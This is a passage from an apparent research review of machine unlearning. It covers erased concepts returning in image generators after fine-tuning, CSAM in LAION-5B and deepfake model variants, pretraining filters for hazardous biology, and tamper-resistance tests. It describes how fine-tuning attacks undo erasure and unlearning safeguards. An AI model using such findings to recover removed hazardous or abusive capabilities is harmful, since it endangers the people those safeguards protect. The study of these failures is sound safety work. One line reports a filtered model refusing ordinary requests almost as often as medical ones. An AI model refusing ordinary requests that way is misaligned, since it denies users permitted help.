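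How often the tester asks also matters. Most evaluations take only the model's single most probable answer, whereas users get answers drawn at random from the model's probabilities. *Leak@k* (2026) found that almost all existing unlearning methods fail when researchers draw answers repeatedly. If each answer has a 2% chance of revealing a fact, the chance that at least one of 100 answers does so is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Repeated attempts also produce more correct guesses by chance, so the model that was never taught the fact has to get the same number of attempts. People who don't know which model wrote each answer should then check whether a sample of the answers really contains the fact.

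Producing a model that never learned a pretrained fact would require a separate pretraining run. Without one, the best available substitute is to retrain the unlearned model on independent facts and check whether the removed facts return. In that test, the pretrained facts mostly came back.

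## Image generators in which an erased concept returns

Image generators make it easy to see whether unlearned knowledge has come back. If a model was trained to forget Jennifer Aniston, for example, anyone can request a portrait of her and check whether it looks like her. Companies also fine-tune these generators heavily, so they are useful for studying what happens when one organisation removes a concept and another continues training the model.

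### From a prompt to a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. To train one, developers take a captioned picture $x_0$ and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the examples range from slightly grainy pictures to almost pure noise. A network called the denoiser learns to predict $\epsilon$ from the noisy picture and the caption. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts what to remove, removes some of it and repeats, often about 50 times. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open family of such models, works on a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end.

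The prompt first passes through a text encoder, which turns each word into a vector. The denoiser then reads these vectors through *cross-attention*, which Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, write as

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Each position in the unfinished picture has a query (a row of $Q$), and each word has a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The number of entries in each vector is $d$. Each position receives an average of the word values, weighted most toward words whose keys match its query. For the prompt "a horse in a field", the positions where the horse is forming might draw mainly on the value for "horse".

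Concept erasure usually makes a name lead somewhere else. UCE (unified concept editing) changes only the matrices that turn words into keys and values. If $W$ is one of these matrices, $e_{\text{name}}$ the vector for a celebrity's name and $e_{\text{sub}}$ the vector for a substitute such as "a celebrity", UCE calculates a new matrix $W'$ with

$$W' e_{\text{name}} \approx W e_{\text{sub}}$$

while keeping the results for other words close to what they were. The denoiser then receives nearly the same signal for the name as it used to receive for the substitute. ESD (erased stable diffusion) fine-tunes the model until its noise prediction for the name matches its prediction for no prompt at all. MACE (mass concept erasure) combines a direct calculation like UCE's with LoRA fine-tuning.

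UCE leaves every weight outside those matrices as it was, including whatever the denoiser uses to draw the face.

### Fine-tuning on other celebrities

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether erasure survives ordinary fine-tuning. They applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4 to remove 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds) or unsafe content such as violence and harassment. They then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps, mostly with LoRA, on other material of the same kind, such as 25 images each of ten celebrities they had not erased, or five images each of things such as trout, roses and lobsters.

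The table shows how often, in per cent, the models produced the erased concept before and after this fine-tuning. SHS, EraseDiff and SDD also erase concepts by fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
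| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Suriyakumar and colleagues call this form of relearning *concept resurgence*. The celebrity results are the clearest evidence for it. A model can't learn what Jennifer Aniston looks like from pictures of Elizabeth Taylor, so if it can draw Aniston again after training on them, her face must still have been encoded in its weights. Results were similar for Stable Diffusion v2.1. After erasure with ESD, its celebrity score rose from 29.1% to 92.9% and its unsafe-content score from 15.5% to 78.0%.

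Not every row shows the concept returning. SalUn had barely removed the objects before fine-tuning. UCE's results change little because it already allowed unsafe content 64.9% of the time before any fine-tuning, which left little to bring back. Its edit works best for concepts tied to particular words that it can redirect, such as a person's name, and violence isn't tied to any single word.

The fine-tuning images were also not completely unrelated to the erased concepts. Some of the celebrity captions read "A portrait of" followed by a name, the same wording the test used for the erased celebrities. Similar wording helped restore forgotten names in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, and may have done so here. The celebrity images were AI-generated, and if the original Stable Diffusion made them, fine-tuning partly trained the erased model to imitate the original. A company that fine-tunes on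 photographs of its own furniture might see less of the erased concept return.

Erasing more concepts at once made their return worse for ESD, but not for the other six methods. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps on 250 images were enough to start bringing them back. LoRA fine-tuning after UCE restored nothing, and fine-tuning all the weights restored very little. For ESD, most of the protection came from changing the cross-attention weights, and also changing all the others added only a little.

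A user can receive erased content without asking for it. One model drew an erased object, a car, when asked for an airplane. This happened in under 1% of 2,000 prompts.

*Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) reports that a forgotten training image can also become recoverable after the developer makes the model unlearn other images. Honouring a new deletion request could therefore undo an earlier one.

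### Why the concepts come back

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the return with a simplified denoiser, a single matrix $W$ that predicts the noise as $Wx_t$. Let $P_C$ be the projection onto the directions $C$ that represent the erased concept. They assume perfect erasure, so $P_C W = 0$, and derive a lower bound on the part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls in those directions:

$$\lVert P_C \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t \rVert \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

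Here $\alpha_t$ corresponds to $\bar\alpha_t$ above, and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $C$ and the directions $S$ of the fine-tuning gradients. A second bound implies that even a small gradient can change the weights a lot in directions where the fine-tuning images vary little. The paper's conclusion is that any overlap brings back some of the concept.

The bound doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Since $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap of any direction in $S$, one fine-tuning direction at right angles to $C$ makes it zero, and the bound is then trivial. It's also possible to calculate this gradient exactly. Under their assumptions,

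$$P_C \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_C$$

which doesn't depend on the fine-tuning images. Random noise has a component in every direction, so the model has to learn again how to predict it in the directions that erasure set to zero. This restores a general ability to denoise, but it can't restore a particular face. In the simplified model, perfect erasure left no trace of the face, and the new images don't contain it.

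The real model must have kept the face somewhere that erasure didn't reach. Sondej and Yang's explanation for language models seems to fit better. They propose that later training repairs widely used representations that unlearning had damaged. If ESD mainly weakened the model's response to celebrity names in general, training on ten other celebrities would repair that response for the erased ones too.

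### Neighbours with overlapping activations

Erasure could try to reach further into the model, but related concepts get in the way. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, recorded activations at one cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion v1.4, halfway through generation. They define a concept's region, $R$, as the activations from all prompts that produce pictures of it, plus a small margin. For a target concept $u$, entanglement is the share of its region that other concepts also occupy:

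$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\bigl(R_u \cap \bigcup_{c \ne u} R_c\bigr)}{\text{vol}(R_u)}$$

The estimated $\kappa$ is 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and only 0.27 for castles. Horses share most of their region with donkeys, foals and mares.

They then prove a lower limit on the damage. Suppose that after erasure no prompt produces the target with a probability above $\varepsilon$, and that changing an activation by one unit changes that probability by at most $L$. The activations that used to produce the target must then move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. A share $\kappa$ of them belongs to other concepts as well, so the average movement for other concepts is at least

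$$\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

The theorem assumes that erasure moves every activation in the horse region, including those from donkey prompts that never produced a horse. Wang and colleagues checked this assumption for six methods and found that it held. But a future method might separate the two kinds of prompt at another layer and leave the donkey activations unchanged. The result therefore describes current methods well but is weaker as a limit on all possible methods.

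The experiments are convincing without the theorem. Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on five targets, and none removed the named target from more than 90% of pictures while preserving more than 80% of the model's accuracy on concepts close to it. The most aggressive, STEREO, removed the target 99.8% of the time but preserved only 18% of that accuracy. The share preserved was lowest where entanglement was greatest, falling from 32% after erasing castles to 2% after erasing dogs. SEOT preserved 85%, but prompts that only hinted at the target, as a jockey at a racetrack hints at a horse, still produced it 24.5% of the time.

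That link from "jockey" to the picture of a horse is a residual association. Erasure redirected the word "horse", but words that usually accompany it still lead to the same features. Replacing the text encoder might not solve the problem. In FLUX, a newer generator, the text encoder's representations of five targets showed no measurable overlap with other concepts. Yet ESD still cut accuracy on neighbouring concepts to about 40% or less of its original level, while unrelated concepts stayed above 95%, so some of the sharing must arise inside the denoiser. All of these tests used everyday objects, so they don't show how entangled real people or harmful content are.

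### Starting from different noise

The same prompt gives a different picture each time because generation starts from new random noise, but benchmarks often use one fixed starting noise per prompt. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) examined models from which various methods had erased nudity. They took the prompts that had passed with the fixed noise and generated 20 more pictures for each from random noise. Nudity returned in 7% of the pictures after ESD, 25% after UCE and 55% after FMN, which had removed very little to begin with. SalUn had the lowest rate, 1%, but also the worst picture quality of the methods tested.

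Testing with random noise instead of fixed noise didn't raise the overall failure rate. ESD failed on 14.0% of prompts with the fixed noise and in 12.75% of the 4,000 pictures from random noise. However, passing once doesn't show that a particular prompt is safe.

Komaei Koma and colleagues trace the problem to how the methods train. Unlearning uses few steps, because more would damage the rest of the model. Many random starting points never produce the unwanted concept, so training on them does little. When the researchers generated 20 candidates at a time and trained on the four that showed the concept most clearly, the return rate fell from 7% to 2% for ESD and from 25% to 10% for another method, EAP.

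A follow-up on faster generators shows that a small test can mislead. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, trained EAP on deliberately difficult starting noise. Failures rose from 12 to 14 out of 200 with one fixed noise per prompt, but fell from 297 to 168 out of 4,000 with 20 noises per prompt.

### Concepts that are harmless apart

Some unwanted pictures combine things that are acceptable separately. Mansi and colleagues give the example of a child drinking beer. A developer can't erase children or beer without ruining many ordinary pictures. The model may also produce the combination without having been trained on it, because these generators can combine things they learned separately. In that case, the weights contain the two concepts and a general ability to combine them, but no record of the unwanted picture to delete.

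Mansi and colleagues try to weaken the combination while keeping its parts. They also found that the neurons most closely tied to a concept change as unlearning proceeds, so the selection soon becomes outdated in methods such as SalUn that choose weights only once, at the start. Their method, TRuST, reselects the neurons during training. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, it was among the better compromises, removing the target in 94% of pictures and preserving 76% of accuracy on its neighbours.

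### From LAION-5B to fine-tuned descendants

The most serious documented case of inherited harm involves both illegal training images and a model's ability to combine legal ones. Developers trained the first Stable Diffusion models on parts of LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion links to captioned web images that the nonprofit LAION published for research. In a December 2023 report for the Stanford Internet Observatory, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with records of known child sexual abuse material and found many hundreds of matches.

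Counts of the images differ. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, report more than 3,200 suspected images. LAION (2024) writes that the Stanford report had validated 1,008 live links. In its own review, LAION removed 2,236 links after checking against lists from child-protection organisations. It considers this an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. LAION withdrew the dataset, published a cleaned version in August 2024, and concluded that automatic filters alone aren't reliable enough for data on this scale.

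Cleaning the dataset didn't change the models that developers had already trained on it. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with open weights, which anyone could download and modify. Its safety filter was separate from the model, and users could switch it off. By the time of the Stanford report, newer versions made harmful content much harder to produce, but an older version remained the most popular for explicit imagery. Stability AI told O'Brien and Hadero that it had not released that version and hosted only filtered ones. "We can't take that back," said Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, because so many people had copies on their own computers.

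Runway, a company that had worked with Stability AI, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The following year, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, still reported more than 3 million monthly downloads of the model there. They also found almost 35,000 public model variants for depicting identifiable people, downloaded nearly 15 million times in total. Of the 2,000 they examined more closely, 96% targeted women, and many signalled an intention to produce intimate images without consent. The variants descend from several base models, not only Stable Diffusion 1.5.

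The chain of models is well documented, but how much the illegal images contributed is less certain. Before the Stanford report, researchers assumed that generators produced abuse imagery by combining adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children. The Stanford group thought the illegal images probably contributed as well. Even the highest of these counts is less than one in a million of the links in LAION-5B, so a model trained without those images might have had much the same ability. In that case, removing every illegal image would not be enough to stop a model from producing abuse imagery.

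### Whether filtering the base prevents misuse

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested a stricter proposal to remove all pictures of children from the training data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless substitute, measuring whether the resulting model could draw a child wearing glasses. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in a dataset. The best found 94% of them, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions.

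They then trained generators on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering made the substitute only slightly harder to produce, and it also distorted innocent pictures, such as those of playgrounds and mothers. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps the weights private and none when the weights are public, because fine-tuning can reintroduce a concept even after perfect filtering. An earlier team had tried a more drastic filter that removed all people. This did stop its model from drawing people, but few customers would want such a generator.

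A developer who filters its own pictures may still import associations from someone else's data through pretrained components. Creţu and colleagues, for example, followed standard practice and trained only the denoiser from scratch, using a text encoder and an autoencoder (the part that compresses and expands pictures) that others had pretrained.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, are more hopeful about filtering. They argue that obstacles reduce harm even when a determined person can get around them. One example is DALL-E 2, for which OpenAI filtered the training data, blocked certain prompts and kept the weights private. Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used it at scale to make intimate fakes of particular people. It is unclear from this example how much filtering contributed, because keeping the weights private also prevented users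 from modifying the model.

The two studies are compatible because Creţu and colleagues asked whether a determined person could succeed, while Kamachee and colleagues considered how many people would. The continued popularity of the older Stable Diffusion model suggests that later safeguards made a difference, but also that people could avoid them by choosing an earlier base model. Filtering a new release is probably worthwhile because it discourages misuse, but it would be unwise to treat it as a guarantee, especially for open weights.

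### When nobody meant to bring it back

A developer might erase 100 celebrities from an image generator before releasing it. If a greeting-card company then fine-tunes the model on licensed portraits of other people, a customer could receive a convincing picture of one of the erased actresses. This would happen because the developer's erasure failed to remove her face from the weights and the company's fine-tuning made it accessible again.

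Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer must erase such concepts permanently, or whether responsibility passes to whoever reintroduces them by accident. Their results make it hard to put all the blame on either. Before release, the developer could have fine-tuned the erased model on a few hundred harmless images and checked whether the celebrities returned, as almost all of them would have with ESD. The card company could have repeated the erasure test after its own fine-tuning, with several starting noises per prompt, but only if the developer had told it which people to test for. Now that researchers have published the effect, a developer that advertises a concept as erased can't easily claim that its return was unforeseeable, though a small fine-tuner that relied on the advertising has a better excuse.

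Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers foreseeably contribute to harm they could have reduced when they release capable video generators with open weights and without effective data filtering or other safeguards. They treat early image models such as Stable Diffusion as the precedent. The people who fine-tuned those models to make intimate pictures of real women intended that result.

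## Language models whose base never saw the subject

If the knowledge that returns after unlearning comes from pretraining, it should not return in a model whose base was never trained on the subject. Pretraining a model twice, with and without the relevant documents, is too expensive to do for a single fact, but several groups have now done it for whole subjects. Their filtered models are the closest equivalent in language research to a reference model retrained from random weights.

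### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, most of them web text. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others without the documents that a filter had flagged as related to biological weapons. The filtered subject was the same "proxy" knowledge that *The WMDP Benchmark* tests, which is close to dangerous biology but fairly harmless in itself.

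The filter has two stages. The first is a simple text search for 6,178 scientific terms that are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. A large language model extracted the terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had marked as relevant, and a second check narrowed the list. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 91% of the total, go straight into the training data. The rest go to a small classifier that separates the hazardous topics from general biology.

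The "strong" filter skips the classifier and deletes everything the word list catches, which is 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The "weak" filter does the same for most of pretraining, but uses the classifier in the last 50 billion tokens, where the developers had put more scientific text. Both delete a lot of harmless material. On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it caught was relevant. That share is probably much lower on the web, where such documents are rarer. When the researchers removed only documents the classifier scored above 0.5, they lost 0.94% of the pretraining data.

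Measuring what the models knew is hard because shortcuts can raise scores on the WMDP biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answers. (Part of the 41-point gain that an RMU model made after training on school mathematics may therefore have come from recovering its skill at multiple choice.) O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions that all three models could guess. They also ran a version that hides the options from the model and compares the probability it assigns to each answer. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

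| Model | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Options hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, but stayed nine or ten points above chance on multiple choice. That gap could reflect remaining shortcuts, knowledge of ordinary biology or documents that the filter missed. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it isn't good evidence that filtering helps.

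The unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject. The researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the full benchmark, and it scored 43.0% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 64.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Filtering therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would have in a commercial model.

### Training on harmless text and on the subject itself

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied *circuit breaking*, a post-training unlearning method related to RMU, to the unfiltered model. It trains LoRA adapters until the activations for forget-set text are at right angles to the original ones. They also tested a variant that adds training against changes to the activations designed to bring the knowledge out. On ordinary tests, both methods did about as well as filtering.

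The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* calls for this comparison, with a reference model trained from random weights. The models had the same architecture and were fine-tuned on the same text, so the knowledge that came back after circuit breaking must have come from the hazardous documents in pretraining. The result covers one subject and two closely related unlearning methods, but it is the most direct evidence from language models that unlearning can leave the base model's knowledge in place.

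O'Brien and colleagues' better-known result comes from an attack in which they fine-tuned the models on the hazardous-topic papers themselves, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest earlier attack in their survey of comparable work ran for 3,000 steps. The filtered models were the most resistant, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over post-training methods. This test measures how quickly a model learns the subject, while the WikiText test measures whether it had kept any knowledge of it.

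O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is limited. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think the main obstacle may be getting good training data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, but nobody has measured how much that would slow an attacker.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. The filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking interfered with this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. No combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage used together.

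The approach may not extend to behaviour either. The researchers tested a smaller model whose developers had filtered out toxic text. It was only slightly harder to retrain than an unfiltered model, and easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. A famous singer's biography contains precise facts but appears in many documents, so their hypothesis doesn't settle whether filtering would work for her.

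### Working against a subject during pretraining

Small models know too little about hazardous biology for researchers to study it in them, so some researchers use medicine as a harmless substitute. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares two ways of filtering training data, using models of up to 1.8 billion weights. One removes whole medical documents, and the other removes only the medical words and phrases within documents. The second method can remove a sentence about a disease from an article about farming and keep the rest of the article.

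They express the effect as wasted computing power. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could match the document-filtered model's loss on medical text with about a thirtieth of the compute, and the token-filtered model's loss with less than a seven-thousandth. Both effects grew with model size. (Loss here is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next.)

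Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether a developer could go further and use the removed documents as negative examples. They trained models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion weights on educational web text. Their filter removed the most medical fifth of the corpus, measured in tokens, which included 99% of the medical documents and many others. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical documents. In its simplest form, the two kinds of step are

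$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\text{kept text}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell(\text{medical text})$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $\eta$ the learning rate and $c$ the strength of suppression, set to 5 for the smaller models and 3 for the largest. Gradient ascent on a finished model tends to wreck it. Here, 50 ordinary steps follow each push and can repair the damage to everything except medicine.

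They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed and counted the tokens it needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. The table lists these counts in millions.

| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
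| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression during pretraining multiplied the required training by 20, while applying RMU after pretraining multiplied it by only 1.5. Other abilities declined modestly. Loss on general text was 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's, and performance fell more on biology questions than on general ones, as one would expect for a neighbouring subject.

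In absolute terms, both models needed very little fine-tuning to catch up. At 40,960 tokens per step, the filtered model took two or three steps and the suppressed one took about 51, which is 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi say they have shown only that an attacker needs more training, and only for these attacks and sizes.

They also found that how ignorant a model appears at release is a poor guide to how long that ignorance will last. In one test at the smallest size, they used the same running averages for ordinary and suppression steps in the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Medical loss was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 when they kept the averages separate. Yet the two models needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning to catch up, because nearly all the extra loss vanished within a few steps. Sharing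 the averages also ruined the model's predictions on biology.

### Why filtering looks so weak in DETER

Much of the gap between two or three steps of resistance and the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance* comes from what counts as recovery. Before any fine-tuning, the largest filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's. Since $e^{0.21} \approx 1.23$, the unfiltered model gave the correct next token about 1.23 times the probability that the filtered model did, on (geometric) average. Most words in a medical paper are ordinary English or general scientific prose, and a model can learn the style of an abstract very quickly.

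Glarou and Jaggi's own results on medical questions support this reading. They measured how much worse each 521-million-weight model predicted the correct answers than the unfiltered model did, both before fine-tuning and at the moment its PubMed loss caught up:

| Method | Extra loss on medical answers, before | When PubMed loss caught up |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 |
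| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 5.33 | 2.32 |

The filtered model had caught up on PubMed text but got no better at medical questions, so it had apparently learned to predict medical papers without learning medicine. The RMU row shows that RMU had made the model look far more ignorant, but almost all of that effect disappeared after about four steps, leaving roughly the same gap as filtering. Suppression during pretraining kept more of its effect, though some of its remaining gap may be general damage, because the same model's extra loss on non-medical questions rose from 0.28 to 0.71 during the fine-tuning. By the end of a longer attack, token filtering did as well as suppression on medical questions.

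The subject being removed also differs. Hazardous virology appears mostly in specialist papers, while health comes up in articles about food, sport, history and many other topics. Glarou and Jaggi's definition of medicine also leaves out public health, psychiatry and pregnancy, so much related text could stay in the corpus. Another experiment suggests that this overlap matters a lot. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) filtered biology out of English Wikipedia, where articles divide fairly neatly by topic, and trained a model with 254 million weights on the rest. Their model was about a quarter of the size of Glarou and Jaggi's largest, and they also measured recovery by loss, but filtering resisted recovery much better.

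| Study | Largest model | Removed subject | Measure of recovery | Training needed after filtering, compared with unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | Accuracy on questions | More than 10 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Loss on biology articles | About 7 times |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical papers | 1.5 times (documents), 13 times (tokens) |
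| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical papers | No direct comparison |

The last row has no figure because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered. Their result doesn't show that unlearning an ordinary base model works better than filtering.

Scale probably plays a part as well. The *Deep Ignorance* models had nearly seven times as many weights as the largest DETER model and read about 27 times as many tokens, and Rathi and Radford found that filtering leaves larger models further behind. But in DETER, the fine-tuning needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as the models grew, so a larger model might not have needed more of it. The attacks also differed. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that let each model catch up fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues report a single rate for their hostile fine-tuning. A better-tuned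 attack might well have overcome their models' resistance sooner.

### Knowing nothing and learning slowly

All of these comparisons assume that a model that knows less about a subject will take longer to learn it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this need not be true.

One of their examples needs only two weights. A model predicts $abx$, where the input $x$ is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is $x$ itself. The squared error (halved for convenience) and its gradients are

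$$L = \tfrac12(ab-1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = b\,(ab-1), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = a\,(ab-1)$$

With weights (0, 1), the model answers 0 whatever the input, so its output contains no information about the correct answer. The gradient for $a$ is −1, and one training step of size 1 moves the weights to (1, 1), where the model's answer is always correct. With weights (0, 0), the model also always answers 0, but both gradients are zero, so it never learns.

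A large network can likewise have many different sets of weights that compute exactly the same function. These versions give the same answers at release, but further training changes them at different speeds. Rosati and colleagues took the unfiltered and strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, rewrote the weights of each without changing what it computed, and trained every version on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates, keeping 100 questions back for testing. The figures are averages of three runs, except in the first column, which gives the median.

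| Model | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 225 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rewritten | 125 | 69.3 | 54.0 |

The filtered model was slow to learn the training questions, but this slowness disappeared when its weights were changed without changing the function they compute. The unfiltered model could also be made slower than the filtered one, although nobody had removed anything from its training data. A developer therefore can't treat slow relearning as proof that the knowledge is absent, or promise that removing the documents will make relearning slow.

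The paper's introduction goes further and calls the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* an artifact of how the weights represent the model. The evidence for that is thinner. On unseen questions, the rewritten filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, although with 100 questions and three runs that could be noise. Some of the questions can also be guessed from the options, and O'Brien and colleagues had taken care to exclude such questions. More importantly, the researchers sped up the filtered model for this comparison but report no sped-up version of the unfiltered one. If a safety guarantee has to hold for the fastest version of a model, as Rosati and colleagues argue, the fair comparison is between the fastest versions of both models.

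The experiment is also short, with about 3% as many updates as the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, so it doesn't show what would happen over 10,000 steps. It also trained the models on benchmark questions instead of scientific papers. In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues describe the result more cautiously, as "a limit on standalone certification, not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering".

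Their objection has more force against experiments that infer leftover knowledge from relearning speed alone. In another of their tests, a small pretrained language model that they had never taught to tell two kinds of news story apart learned to do so in about 75 updates. A copy that they had taught and then made to unlearn the distinction needed about 252. Judged by speed, the copy that had once known the distinction would look like the more ignorant one. (The untaught model was also much worse at recognising other kinds of story, so the two weren't perfectly matched.)

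The WikiText result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on comparing how quickly models learn the subject. Rewriting the weights might change how quickly a model recovers knowledge it already has, but it can't add facts that were in neither the pretraining data nor the new text.

### What only the base-model developer can do

Filtering adds little computation if the developer decides on it before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, building and running the full two-stage filter added 0.83%. Suppression during pretraining adds about 2% to the computation and between a third and a half to the memory needed for the model's weights and training state. Shilov and colleagues tested a third option, which sends what the model learns from flagged text into a reserved set of weights and sets those weights to zero after training. This slowed general learning by 6%, but it worked better on documents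 that the labels had missed, because the model tended to store what it learned from them in the reserved weights too. On biology, it resisted relearning about as well as strict filtering.

The greater drawback is that the model loses useful abilities. A hospital has little use for a base model that never learned medicine, and even a narrow filter removes harmless science along with the target. Document filtering can also make a model harder to control. When Rathi and Radford trained their document-filtered model to refuse medical questions, it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models didn't have this problem.

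A fine-tuner can't use any of these methods, because they all require the pretraining corpus and a complete training run. For the 6.9-billion-weight models, one run took about five days on 128 GPUs, and the contract that covered all of the project's pretraining cost $476,000. Commercial base models cost far more. The developer would also have to pay for another complete run if it decided to exclude a subject after training, so someone who asks for removal after release would have to wait for the next base model.

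The fine-tuner can still choose a filtered base, apply unlearning to it, and control which documents the finished system may look up. To choose well, the fine-tuner has to know what the developer filtered out and how thoroughly. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

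## When a fine-tuner takes on the developer's duties under the EU AI Act

A fine-tuner who wants to know what a developer filtered out of a base model depends on what the developer chooses to publish, unless the law requires more. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to document their models. The European Commission has explained when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties, and ordinary fine-tuning falls far below its threshold.

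Public authorities enforce these duties, and the fines go to public budgets. Someone defamed or injured by a model has to seek compensation under other law, such as the rules on defective software. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover only the AI Act, not liability. A fine-tuner may therefore have to pay for harm even if it has no duties as a model provider.

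### Providers and deployers

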